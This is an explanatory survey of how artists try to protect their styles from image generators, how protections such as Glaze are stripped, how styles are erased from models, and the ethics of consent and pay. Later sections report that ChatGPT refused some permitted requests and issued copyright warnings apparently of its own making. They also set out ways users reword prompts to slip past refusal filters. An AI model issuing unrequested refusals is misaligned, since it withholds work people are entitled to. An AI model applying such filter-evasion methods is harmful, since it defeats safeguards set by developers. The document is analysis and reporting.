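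Hönig and colleagues conclude that all the protections "can be easily bypassed". A figure of 40% still means that people preferred the imitation from unprotected art three times out of five, so a little protection remained. That protection disappeared when the researchers took the best of four methods for each picture, but this gave the imitator four attempts and the comparison model only one. The raters were crowd workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached didn't want to take part. An artist might notice faults that the crowd workers missed, though many customers would miss them too.

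#### The Glaze team's reply

The Glaze team thanked the researchers for warning it before publication, and confirmed that the cleaning greatly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. It released version 2.1 in response. Its main technical objection was that cleaning also removes the artist's own detail, which especially damages faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures. After running the researchers' code, the team acknowledged that it produced better pictures than the team's own version of the method.

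The team also objected to what it took to be the paper's message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. It compared Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though people sometimes get past them. Hönig and colleagues had made the narrower claim that an artist who trusts a weak tool may post work she would otherwise have kept offline.

#### LightShed

Anyone can download the protection tools and study how they alter a picture, and Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues used this to develop *LightShed* (2025). Their software recognised 99.98% of pictures altered with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on unaltered ones. It could also remove the changes, and it worked on Glaze and several other tools. The changes are hard for people to see but have a regular structure. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025)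 describes LightShed as amplifying that structure.

The 99.98% is a detection rate and doesn't measure how well a model can imitate an artist from the cleaned pictures. Detection alone doesn't necessarily harm artists. If a company detects Marren's altered pictures and discards them, the model won't train on her work, which is what she wanted. She is harmed if the company cleans the pictures and uses them. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use tools like Nightshade "are still at risk". The LightShed researchers share their code only on request and say they want to help improve the defences. The Glaze team's page on the tool's limits lists IMPRESS and the method of Hönig and colleagues as known attacks, but not LightShed.

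Glaze 2.1 may not have held up for long either. *GLEAN* (2024), a removal method developed against that version, reports promising results.

### Why the same setting protects some pictures and not others

All of these tests average over many pictures, but an artist wants to know how well the one she is about to post will be protected. In November 2026, Kang and colleagues measured protection for individual pictures. They protected each of 300 artworks, from historical paintings to modern digital art, with six methods at nine strengths, from 2/255 to 18/255. The methods included StyleProtect but not Glaze. The researchers then trained a separate LoRA on each protected picture and generated 20 images with it.

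They scored the protection by comparing these images with the original artwork, mainly using the style similarity score CSD:

s = (S_o − S_p) / (S_o − S_b)

S_o is the average similarity when the imitator trains on the original, S_p when it trains on the protected version, and S_b when it doesn't train at all. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. If S_o, S_p and S_b are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, the score is (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.5, so the protection has removed half of what the imitator would have gained from training.

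To decide how much protection is enough, five people looked at examples and chose the score at which about half of the generated images had lost the style or were too distorted to use. Their choices ranged from 0.35 to 0.60 on CSD, and the median, 0.40, became the "50% threshold". Passing it is a modest achievement, because around half of the imitations may still be usable and an imitator can easily make 20 and keep the best. For a stricter 80% threshold, the median was 0.65.

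At the same strength, some pictures were almost fully protected and others hardly at all. Two pictures with similar texture and equally visible changes scored 0.95 and 0.02 with the same method. Random choices in LoRA training caused some of this variation, but the differences between pictures were 1.6 to 1.9 times as large. Pictures that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others.

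Kang and colleagues built PATINA, a program that chooses a protection method and strength for each picture. It first applies a short trial protection and measures how the picture and an untrained copy of the model respond. From these measurements it predicts a score for each of the 54 combinations of method and strength, then picks the weakest one that should protect the picture well enough. This takes about 28% of the computation needed to train one LoRA. Training a LoRA for every combination would take about 250 times as much computation as PATINA.

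The researchers compared PATINA with using one setting for every picture, at the same average visibility. They scored both on 100 of the artworks, none of which the program had learned from when it made its predictions:

| Share of works below the threshold on CSD | One setting for all | Chosen for each work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold, average LPIPS 0.15 | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| The same, hardest quarter of works | 48.4% | 3.0% |
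| 80% threshold, average LPIPS 0.20 | 34.5% | 22.8% |
| The same, hardest quarter of works | 74.1% | 33.1% |

The improvement comes from using weaker changes on easy pictures and stronger ones on hard pictures. It is smaller when the results are scored on a different measure from the one used to choose the settings. When the settings were chosen for CSD but the results were scored on general image quality, the share of pictures that passed rose only from 72.2% to 74.9%.

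PATINA's changes were also more visible than artists might like. Their average LPIPS was 0.15, three times the limit that 92% of the artists in the Glaze survey accepted, and only about a third accepted 0.2. The two studies may not have calculated the score in exactly the same way, but PATINA doesn't seem to make strong protection invisible.

#### What happens when the imitator cleans the picture first

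Ordinary JPEG compression did limited damage to the protection. With settings chosen to account for compression, and at an average LPIPS of 0.20, 82.4% of pictures still passed the 50% threshold with PATINA, compared with 79.0% when all pictures shared one setting.

Strong cleaning weakened the protection much more. Even at 18/255, the highest strength tested, the best single method got only 54% of pictures over the threshold. PATINA predicted that no setting would work for 48% of the pictures. A third of these passed anyway, compared with 74% of the others, so its warnings are useful but far from certain. An artist who gets a warning, which the earlier tools didn't give, can post a smaller version of the picture or keep it offline.

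#### Which pictures are hard to protect

Pictures with detailed texture were harder to protect than simple ones. Paintings from WikiArt were easier to protect, on average, than a collection with more flat designs and modern digital art, and texture didn't explain that difference. This is a disadvantage for working illustrators, many of whom make digital art.

The knife marks in Marren's harbour pictures would probably make them hard to protect, although the marks would hide the pixel changes well and might be damaged if somebody tried to remove those changes. The changes would be more visible on her fox illustrations if these have flat colours, and according to the Glaze team, removal works better on smooth pictures.

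### Newer models

These tests all used models from the Stable Diffusion family. When Glaze 2 launched, Zhao told VentureBeat that Stable Diffusion was by far the main way people imitated artists, and that there was no easy way to do it with services such as DALL-E 3. That reasoning is weaker now because many services accept reference pictures.

Glaze's designers built it to counter imitators who train a model on a new style. They acknowledge that it does little to protect styles that models can already imitate, such as van Gogh's or popular kinds of anime.

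Models such as FLUX and Qwen-Image have a different kind of denoiser, and often a different training objective, from the models researchers used to design the protections. According to Kang and colleagues, the older protections often fail against newer editing models, and only a handful of studies have tried to protect pictures from these models. The protection Marren added to a picture in 2023 may therefore do little against someone who uploads it to an editing model today, even if that person has never heard of Glaze.

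### The value of protection that may not last

Artists have to protect a picture before anyone downloads it. After that, they can't improve the downloaded copy's protection, but an imitator can keep the file and wait for better tools. Unlike an update to a virus scanner, which protects every computer that installs it, an update to Glaze does nothing for copies that are already on other people's computers. Artists can protect their pictures again and replace them online, but an internet archive may still have the old versions. Shan and colleagues conceded in the original paper that Glaze was unlikely to remain effective in the long run.

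Temporary protection can still be useful. In the Glaze survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less worried about the theft of a style they no longer used. Protection that lasts three years may cover the period when a style earns the most money. It also gives artists some defense while lawsuits and legislation proceed.

Protection can also discourage people who aren't very determined. Training a model on Hollie Mengert's work cost less than $2, and someone who gets poor results from protected pictures may give up or choose another artist. Removing the protection takes some knowledge and effort, though Hönig and colleagues did it using only existing tools.

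Whether an imperfect tool harms an artist depends largely on what she would do without it. If she has to post her work to find customers, any protection is a gain, and using Glaze takes a few minutes and slightly lowers the quality of her images. If she would otherwise have kept the work offline, trusting the tool could leave her worse off. Both situations seem common. More than 95% of the artists surveyed posted their work online, and about half of these expected to post less or remove pictures because of AI. Of that half, 55% thought doing so would seriously hurt their careers.

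The effort of getting past the protection matters less once people share their models. One person who does it can publish a LoRA, and everyone else can download it without handling a protected picture. The protection therefore probably helps most when few people want to imitate an artist, because nobody may take the trouble to get past it, whereas someone as popular as Greg Rutkowski is likely to have at least one fan who will.

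## Removing styles from models and refusing requests for them

An artist can alter only her own pictures, but a model's developer can leave her work out of the training data, change the trained model to remove her style, suppress the style while the model makes a picture, or refuse requests for it.

### Leaving artists out of the training data

A developer can keep a model from learning Ilse Marren's style from her paintings by removing them from the training data before training. This requires finding all her pictures among billions of web images, and many captions omit her name. Developers can avoid this search by starting with pictures they have permission to use.

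Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, in *CommonCanvas*, did this with pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr that have Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a picture if they credit its maker. They left out pictures whose licences forbid adaptations. About 67 million images remained, of which 26 million can also be used commercially.

Fewer than a third of the images came with any text, so the researchers used a captioning model, BLIP-2, to describe them all. It described a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". Captions like this make imitation by name harder, even if the picture stays in the data, because they omit the name. The project still depended indirectly on scraped web images, since both BLIP-2 and the text encoder, OpenCLIP, had been trained on LAION's data.

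When people compared pictures from these models with pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, they preferred those from the two smaller models 37% and 38% of the time. They showed no significant preference between Stable Diffusion 2 and a larger model, but the larger model's denoiser was about three times the size of Stable Diffusion 2's, so the restricted data did put the models at a disadvantage. The larger model's training set also included the pictures whose licenses don't allow commercial use. On automatic measures, the models were weaker at faces, general photography and paintings.

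The number of pictures was probably not the main problem. When Gokaslan and colleagues trained models with Stable Diffusion 2's design on samples of LAION's data, 10 million images gave about the same automatic quality scores as 1.1 billion. Leaving out a thousand artists with a thousand pictures each would remove less than 0.1% of the 1.1 billion images and would probably hardly reduce general quality.

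According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025), Adobe trains its commercial generator, Firefly, only on data it has a licence for, so that businesses can use the results safely.

Selecting training images by licence doesn't keep out other people's imitations, however. A fan's drawing of Marren's fox can enter the data if the fan posts it under a Creative Commons licence. When Gokaslan and colleagues asked their model for an ice princess, it made a figure much like Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, and a request for a teenage wizard with round glasses produced something like Harry Potter. The likenesses were weaker than Stable Diffusion 2's. The researchers did not test artists' styles.

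Their Flickr pictures were about a decade old, so they predated modern image generators. A newer collection would probably include machine-made imitations too. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* is meant to limit such imitations on its stock-picture site. Contributors of AI-generated pictures may not use artists' names, or phrases such as "in the style of", in their prompts, titles or keywords. A model trained on such pictures would have trouble connecting them with Marren's name. But the rule can't keep out an imitation made by describing her style.

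### Erasing a style from the weights

Retraining a large model from scratch every time an artist objects would cost far too much. Concept erasure changes the finished model instead. One of the best-known methods, ESD, which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, works like guidance in reverse. It trains the model to move away from whatever the artist's name adds to the predicted noise. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the target:

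ε_target = ε_θ₀(z_t, t, ∅) − η · [ε_θ₀(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ₀(z_t, t, ∅)]

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, c for the artist's name, ∅ for the blank caption and η for the strength of the erasure. Training then adjusts the new weights θ to minimise

E‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_target‖²

Suppose the original model predicts 0.20 at some position without the name and 0.30 with it. At η = 1 the target is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, so after training, including "Marren" in a prompt moves the picture away from her style. The developer can do this using only her name, without any of her paintings.

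One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, and another, ESD-u, changes the other layers. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, found that erasing one concept on a single graphics card took about 15 minutes with ESD-x and 20 with ESD-u. That is quick for one artist, but erasing a thousand artists one at a time with ESD-x would take about ten days.

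The main drawback of removing a style is that it can damage the model's ability to draw everything else, because the same weights serve many styles. If the model learned Marren's knife marks together with those of other painters, erasing her style may damage theirs too. Developers usually try to prevent this by giving the training program a list of related concepts to preserve.

Zhang and colleagues found that such a list works less well for styles than for objects. They erased a concept, then compared the model's pictures of 24 other concepts before and after, eight of them closely related to the erased concept, eight moderately and eight distantly. For objects, 39% of the total damage fell on the close group and 29% on the distant one. For styles, the damage was spread almost evenly, with 34.5% on the close group and 32.5% on the distant one. A list of painters similar to Marren would therefore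 protect only a small part of what erasing her affects. These percentages don't show how large the total damage was.

The researchers also copied the erased model's 16 cross-attention layers into the original model, one at a time, to measure how much each contributed to the erasure. The most influential layer accounted for 21% of the effect for styles, 26% for objects and 72% for celebrities. They concluded that styles are poorly suited to ordinary erasure because they are more spread out across the layers than objects are. But styles and objects differ only slightly on this measure, while the effect for celebrities is far more concentrated in one layer. Some of the gap between celebrities and the other two may come from the scoring, which used a face detector for celebrities and CLIP for styles and objects.

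Erasure is also less permanent than its name suggests, since researchers have recovered erased styles from models treated in this way.

### Suppressing a style during generation

Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called CAPE that leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model makes the picture. It first has to work out which of the model's internal signals belong to the style. For a request for a tram in Marren's style, it could compare three prompts:

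- A, a tram in the style of Marren
- P, a bowl of apples in the style of Marren
- N, a tram in the style of Monet

Whatever A and P have in common should mostly be Marren's style, and whatever A and N have in common should mostly be the tram. The program records the denoiser's internal features for all three and looks for directions u that maximise

uᵀ(Σ_AP Σ_PA)u / uᵀ(Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA)u

Each Σ is a covariance matrix, a table of how two sets of features vary together. The numerator is large when a direction responds similarly in both Marren pictures. The denominator grows when it also responds similarly in both trams, and λ, which the researchers set to 0.2, controls how much that counts. The Σ_AA term corrects for directions along which A varies a lot. CAPE keeps the best 15 directions.

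During generation, it reduces these directions in the denoiser's self-attention layers, through which different parts of the picture exchange information:

K′ = K − γ · proj(K) and V′ = V − γ · proj(V)

K and V are the keys and values, and proj means the part of them that lies along the style directions. CAPE leaves the queries unchanged because they have more influence on the layout. The strength γ varies from 0.6 to 1.8 across the picture and is highest where the style is strongest. If a value has a style component of 2.0, a strength of 0.6 reduces it to 0.8 and a strength of 1.8 reduces it to −1.6. CAPE therefore reverses the style signal in the most Marren-like parts of the picture, much as ESD does.

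The researchers tested CAPE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven artists' styles, using three prompts and five random starts for each. The table compares CAPE with ESD and with MACE, which is designed to erase many concepts at once. Higher numbers mean a larger change in style, except in the last two columns.

| Method | Filter correlations | CSD | CLIP style score | Objects still recognised | Preparation |
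|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 0.097 | 0.366 | 4.30 | 93.4% | 898 seconds |
| ESD-u | 0.115 | 0.235 | 2.67 | 93.7% | 1,217 seconds |
| MACE | 0.108 | 0.274 | 4.88 | 97.3% | 180 seconds |
| CAPE | 0.149 | 0.248 | 3.01 | 97.5% | 81 seconds |

CAPE changed textures the most while keeping objects recognisable, and it didn't noticeably slow down generation. But ESD-x came first on CSD, the score designed for artists' styles, and MACE came first on CLIP. Zhang and colleagues point out that a method can raise its CSD score by rebuilding the whole picture. That objection is fair, but it also applies to the filter correlations, on which CAPE came first. No human raters judged whether the artist's style was gone.

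CAPE may also separate style from subject less cleanly than it was designed to. When the researchers swapped P and N, which should have made it suppress the tram instead of the style, the CLIP style score still fell by 2.6, versus 2.7 in the correct order. Random directions lowered the score by 1.7. The researchers attribute this to style and subject sharing much of their structure inside the model.

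The CAPE paper states that the method is less suited to styles that depend on composition or distorted shapes. For example, it might remove Marren's knife marks but leave her high horizon.

### Blocking names

Companies that host a model can also refuse requests for an artist's style. OpenAI said in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that it had added a refusal for pictures in the style of a living artist and would keep a blocklist of living artists' names. The rule doesn't cover dead artists, so in 2025 a reporter for Axios could still experiment with the styles of Keith Haring and LeRoy Neiman in ChatGPT.

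Refusals also block some acceptable requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test based on conversations in which people had tried to get around the company's content rules. Letting the chatbot refuse requests, in addition to the other filters, cut the share of forbidden results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the share of acceptable requests blocked from 5.9% to 14.4%. On typical prompts, fewer than 1% of acceptable requests were blocked. These figures cover all of OpenAI's content rules, and the company gave none for artists' styles alone.

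#### Why a description can replace the name

The denoiser receives only vectors from the text encoder, not the name, and other words can produce vectors with a similar effect. A user who can't type "Ilse Marren" can ask for a tram in thick palette-knife strokes, with a high horizon and black-green shadows. The model has learned what these phrases describe from many captioned pictures. Newer models train on long descriptions of pictures, which probably makes them better at following such a prompt.

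OpenAI knew that people could get round a ban by rewording their requests. Its testers found that they could get round the ban on gory pictures by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. In discussing artists' styles, OpenAI printed two pictures of a cat side by side. The prompt for the first described a "Picasso-inspired" cat with abstract features and bright, bold colours, and the prompt for the second was the same except that it left out "Picasso-inspired". The second prompt still described much of what people associate with Picasso.

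Zhang and colleagues tried removing van Gogh's name and other mentions of his style from prompts. This failed when the prompt described his brushwork and colours instead, or disguised his name with odd spellings, other languages or unusual characters. CAPE weakened the style in all these cases, but the evidence consists of sample pictures. Its operator also has to know which artist to suppress, which is much harder when the prompt contains only a description.

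Describing a style works best for an artist like van Gogh, because most pictures that fit the description are his or copies of his. For a less famous painter, a description may produce only a rough approximation, as written descriptions of objects did in Gal and colleagues' tests.

Blocking descriptions as well would create a worse problem, because a filter strict enough to stop every imitation of Marren would also refuse the styles of many other painters who use palette knives. A service could check the finished picture instead, but style scores often don't distinguish an artist from others with very similar styles. Faces are easier to check. When OpenAI blocked names and also checked the output for public figures, only 0.7% of 500 prompts chosen for their difficulty still produced one.

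### The Studio Ghibli pictures of March 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT that could redraw an uploaded photograph in another style. By the next day people were sharing family photographs and old internet memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his X profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had largely encouraged the trend. The White House posted a Ghibli-style picture of a migrant crying as an officer handcuffed her.

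Demand was so high that OpenAI delayed the release for free users and limited how many images paying users could make. It later said that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images, across all styles, in the first week.

#### A living artist and a studio

The trend seemed to conflict with OpenAI's rule. On the day of the release, OpenAI had announced a "conservative approach" to artists' styles and repeated its refusal to imitate living artists. Hayao Miyazaki, Ghibli's co-founder and best-known director, was still alive and working. The company told Axios that it blocked the styles of "individual living artists" but allowed "broader studio styles", which fans had used for "truly delightful and inspired fan creations".

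The distinction between an individual artist's style and a studio's has some basis. SoraNews24's *Can the Japanese government make AI-generated Ghibli images illegal* (2025) counts 15 character designers across Ghibli's films, and notes that *The Tale of the Princess Kaguya* looks nothing like what most people mean by the Ghibli style. No single person created that style. But prompts with the studio's name probably produce much the same pictures as prompts with Miyazaki's would, so users could get around the block on his name by using the studio's. The distinction also disadvantages artists who work together. If Marren ran a studio with a friend, ChatGPT might refuse requests that used her name but accept those that used the studio's.

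ChatGPT did not apply the rule consistently. In tests for The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, it produced some Ghibli-style pictures but answered other requests with copyright warnings. The Decoder suspected that the language model had come up with the warnings by itself. When Axios asked for images in the style of *The Simpsons*, ChatGPT refused once but otherwise complied readily. Most of the refusals Axios received came after much of the picture had appeared, which suggests that many of the checks ran late during generation.

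OpenAI was loosening its rules more generally at the time. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described a move from blanket refusals to preventing real-world harm. DALL-E 3 had tried to block all pictures of public figures, while the new generator allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. The ban on living artists' styles was unusually strict by comparison.

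#### Responses from Japan

On 16 April 2025, the opposition politician Masato Imai asked in a parliamentary committee whether Ghibli-style pictures were legal. Hirohiko Nakahara, a senior education ministry official, replied that a similar style alone would not infringe copyright, but that a picture similar to or reliant on existing works might, and that the courts would have to decide. The government's Agency for Cultural Affairs had taken the same view of style in a 2024 report, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT 'Ghibli Craze' Sparks Japan's Response*.

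Critics of the trend often quoted a harsh remark of Miyazaki's about AI, but he made it in 2016 about an early animation demonstration. The studio stayed silent, and its producer Toshio Suzuki later explained that he knew people would get bored of the trend (Zotomayor 2026, *Studio Ghibli producer ignored the “Ghibli-style” AI art trend*). Suzuki added that "it only takes a little knowledge to spot a fake". According to GamesRadar+'s *Studio Ghibli is "not feeling negative" about the AI Ghibli filter trend*, the studio doesn't feel negative about the trend as long as nobody makes a lot of money from it. A famous studio can wait for a fashion to pass more easily than an illustrator whose clients might use the imitation instead.

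Other Japanese companies objected more strongly after OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reports that Sora 2 had the same block on living artists' styles, although a demonstration included the Ghibli style. (DALL-E 3 already had such a block in 2023, before the Ghibli backlash that the article gives as the reason for it.) On 27 October CODA, a trade body for Japanese film, anime, game and publishing companies, asked OpenAI not to train on its members' works without permission. It argued that letting owners object afterwards was not enough, because Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand.

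#### The rules in 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) do not mention artists' styles, so they neither confirm nor withdraw the earlier rule. Both describe checks on the prompt, uploaded pictures and the finished image. The check on uploads could stop someone who uploads Marren's ferry painting instead of typing her name, but only if OpenAI's rules forbade this and the software recognised the painting as hers.

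Midjourney seems to have been more permissive, at least in late 2023, when the living film director Wes Anderson was the most popular name in its prompts.

### Which measures survive the release of the weights

Someone who downloads the weights can leave out blocks on artists' names and checks on generated pictures as easily as they can leave out Stable Diffusion's original safety checker. They can leave out CAPE just as easily because, although it works inside the denoiser, it changes the calculation only while its code is running. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CAPE doesn't remove the style from the weights.

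Concept erasure stays in the downloaded file, so a user who types Marren's name gets the altered result by default. It helps only if the developer erases her style before the first release, because older copies can still imitate it.

Leaving an artist's work out of the training data is the most durable way to keep her style out of a model, because there is no earlier knowledge of it to recover. But a user can still add her style with a LoRA trained on a few of her pictures, or give one of them to a model that accepts reference images. Removing styles and refusing requests for them therefore mainly stop people who would type her name but wouldn't go looking for her pictures.

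## Consent, credit and pay: the artists' case and the replies

Artists who object to image generators usually have one or more of four complaints: developers trained on their work without asking, the generated images compete with their work, their names end up on pictures they didn't make, and nobody credits or pays them. Answering one complaint may not resolve the others. Three of these complaints match the "3C" framework of consent, credit and compensation, which *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) attributes to interviews with 20 creative professionals.

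### Training without permission

Suppose a developer trains a model on the harbour pictures that Ilse Marren posted online to attract clients. Her argument is:

1. The developer used her pictures to build a product.
2. Using someone's work to build a product requires that person's permission.
3. She didn't give it.
4. So the developer wronged her.

The dispute is mostly about the second premise. OpenMind's *Colonizing Art* reports that some developers reply that training resembles the way people take inspiration from other artists. An art student can study every picture Marren has posted, learn to use a palette knife from them and sell the resulting paintings, and hardly anyone thinks the student needs permission.

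Artists do have rules about how they may use each other's work, though. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) is an interview study of queer artists, one of whom compared scraping with "tracing". Fan artists condemn tracing, which means directly copying another fan's drawing without credit or consent, but they accept the use of a base drawing that someone has made available. The comparison works well when a model reproduces a whole picture, but less well when it imitates a style, because someone who paints a new tram in Marren's manner hasn't traced anything.

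Scale is the more common objection to the comparison with students. A student needs years to learn Marren's style, becomes one competitor and will probably move on to a style of their own. A model learns thousands of styles in a few weeks, and everyone with a copy can use them. People may have tolerated imitation partly because it was slow. *Unlimited Editions* (2025) makes the related argument that an artist's work has value partly because one person can make only a limited amount in a lifetime.

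But it's hard to see why scale should create a need for permission where there was none. If one student doesn't have to ask, a million students don't either, even if together they put Marren out of business. Scale increases the harm, so the argument from scale is about competition. The comparison with students refutes the claim that all learning without permission is theft, but it doesn't settle whether a company may copy pictures to build something it sells, because a student only has to look at them.

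Permission wouldn't satisfy every artist either. Another participant in the same study thought asking for consent would make the models much more ethical, but still worried that people would use them to make pictures that demean others.

### Competing with the people who supplied the pictures

A client who would once have hired an illustrator can now generate a picture, which the model can make only because it trained on artists' pictures. Artists argue that developers treat them unfairly by building their replacement out of their own unpaid work, even if no output copies any particular picture. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (Ghosh and Fossas, 2022) made an early version of this argument, describing profits that had moved from the creators of art to the owners of models.

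The best reply is that competition often harms people without wronging them, and that cheap pictures benefit everyone who couldn't draw or pay for them before. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) notes that people can now make artistic and photorealistic images without professional training, and cites a comparison with the arrival of photography. Some of these users care a lot about originality. For *The Prompt Artists* (2023), Chang, Druga and colleagues interviewed 11 heavy users, some of whom ran image searches to check that their pictures were unique. All 11 belonged to the artistic community inside a technology company with its own image generators, so they are not typical users.

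The artists' argument depends on a difference between image generators and cameras, which took work from portrait painters but were not made from their portraits. It therefore also depends on whether a model needs the artists' work. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a model with no prior exposure to art that learned to imitate styles from a few examples, about as well as models trained on large amounts of art. If this holds more widely, a generator trained on photographs and licensed pictures could take over much ordinary illustration work. Marren's complaint about that generator would then be no stronger than a portrait painter's complaint about cameras, although the generator would still need some of her pictures to imitate her style.

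Generators' speed makes this complaint more serious in practice. A human imitator might spend days on a harbour picture and has to charge for that time, while a generator can produce 20 versions before Marren answers the client's email.

Access is a good reason to have image generators but a weak reason to let them imitate living artists by name. A teacher who needs a picture of a harbour for a worksheet loses very little if adding "Ilse Marren" to the prompt has no effect.

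### Putting an artist's name on other people's pictures

People use an artist's name to identify who made a picture, and clients use it to find her. When users publish imitations with the prompts, her name becomes attached to work she didn't make and may dislike. This misleads her clients, so people shouldn't use her name this way without her agreement. Greg Rutkowski and Hollie Mengert both objected to this use of their names. For *Artists as Digital Assets*, mxeddie (2024) searched the prompt marketplace PromptBase for several artists and found plenty of sellers offering their styles.

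The usual reply is that nobody owns a style. Painters have always borrowed from each other, and a rule against it would stop Marren from using what she learned from earlier harbour painters. One could add that typing her name into a prompt is at least honest, since it credits the source.

Marren can accept all of this, agree that anyone may paint dark harbours with a palette knife, and object only to the use of her name to generate them. A critic who writes that a painting is "after Marren" tells readers that she didn't paint it. A search engine may show a generated harbour beside her name without the "after". If she paints 20 harbours a year, one enthusiast can publish more than that in an afternoon, so the imitations could soon outnumber the originals.

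In *The New Art Forgers*, Geddes (2026) lists reasons why the public also has an interest in correct attribution, including lower search costs for buyers, less misinformation and the demand for authentic art. The quality of the imitations also matters to illustrators. *Copying style, Extracting value* (2024), a study that showed illustrators imitations of their own styles, found that the software had reproduced colours, shading and textures, but in a shallow and predictable way.

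This seems the hardest of the four complaints to rebut. It is also the easiest to address, because a company can block an artist's name or leave it out of training captions. But this removes the credit along with the confusion, and someone who describes the artist's style instead may never learn whose it is.

### Credit and pay

The case for payment is that developers earn money from models whose value comes partly from the pictures they were trained on. People who contribute to a valuable product should get some credit and a share of the income. Artists contributed and got neither, so developers owe them something.

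Developers can answer that any one work contributes very little. If a model trained on 600 million images and 200 of them were Marren's, removing hers would not visibly change most of the pictures it generates. But a developer could say the same to every other contributor, and without any of their images there would be no model. The reply is a good reason to make each payment small. If a company set aside $50 million for those 600 million images, it would pay about 8 cents for each, and Marren would get $17.

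The reply fails when a user asks for Marren by name, because her pictures then matter far more than 200 random ones. A fair scheme might therefore pay very little for training and much more for imitation.

Dividing the credit is harder, because artists, the people who train models and the people who write prompts could all claim some, and attribution methods can't yet measure their shares (*Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?*, 2023). For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), Lima and Redmiles ran an AI art competition with 432 laypeople, who most often assigned authorship and copyright to the model's users and to the artists whose work had trained it.

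### What artists say

The first large protest was on ArtStation, the portfolio site whose name many early users of image generators put in their prompts. AI-generated pictures began appearing on its homepage in early December 2022. Users responded by posting a red "no" sign over the letters "AI", and by 14 December it filled the site's trending page. PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) reports that thousands of users took part, while The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* counts hundreds of artists. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reports thousands of uploads within a week. The counts may come from different days, and some artists may have posted more than once.

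ArtStation answered that it did not want to stifle AI research, and promised a tag that artists could use to forbid training on their work. It would not add the tag by default, according to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*, and some users deleted their accounts.

A protest shows that many artists are angry, but not what share of them are. *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (2023), by Jiang and others, doesn't show this either, because it reviews harms such as lost income, damaged reputations and plagiarism rather than surveying a sample. The surveys' results differ widely, largely because they reached different people.

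Shan and colleagues received 1,207 responses to their survey for Glaze, a tool that alters pictures to disrupt training, with 96% coming from full-time or part-time professional artists. Among the artists, 97% expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security, and 88% thought it would discourage new students. These were expectations from the first months after Stable Diffusion's release, not reports of lost work.

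Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed 459 people between March and September 2023 for *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*. They recruited roughly half through social media, flyers, artists' groups and personal contacts, and the rest through a commercial survey panel. Anyone over 18 who identified as an artist or worked in the arts could take part. About 62% agreed that AI models threaten art workers, but 45% also called them a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both statements. Four in five wanted developers to disclose in detail which images they train on.

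Artists in that survey disagreed about who should own a picture that someone else generates in their style. Some 41% agreed that the imitated artist should own it, 39% that the user should and 27% that the model's creators should. These were separate questions, so respondents could agree with more than one. The survey provides little evidence about illustrators, the people most exposed to imitation, because only nine respondents identified as such.

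Opinion looks far more hostile in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), for which Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Three quarters of the artists earned their living mainly from their art. The researchers recruited 35 through a convention and trusted contacts, and the other 343 through social media posts. Those recruited through social media had to show evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio. Of all respondents, 99% disliked generative AI (92% strongly), and 88% never used image generators in their work.

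The gap between 45% approval and 99% dislike is not good evidence that artists' opinions have changed since 2023. Jiang and colleagues started recruiting from the social network of their first author, a professional illustrator, and presented the survey as a study of effects on the workplace. They acknowledge that this could attract people with strong negative views. Nearly nine in ten respondents lived in the United States, Canada or Europe.

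Of the artists surveyed, 90% said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, but 54% said it had reduced their income, and 43% said their income had not changed. A third reported shorter deadlines. Clients' attitudes to AI varied a lot. One illustrator had publishers who strictly banned it and advertising clients who were less opposed. Some artists now record themselves working to prove a picture is theirs, and one had gained customers who wanted handmade work.

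A British survey by the Society of Authors found fewer losses, at least early on. *The Silent Collapse*, by the picture agencies' trade body CEPIC, cites the survey's findings that 26% of illustrators had lost work to AI by early 2024 and 37% had lost income.

### What happened to work and sales

Artists' reports can't show what would have happened without AI. The best studies compare artists or markets that AI affected strongly with similar ones that it affected less. For example, if illustrators' uploads fell by 12% and comic artists' by 2%, AI would account for about 10 percentage points of the illustrators' decline, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

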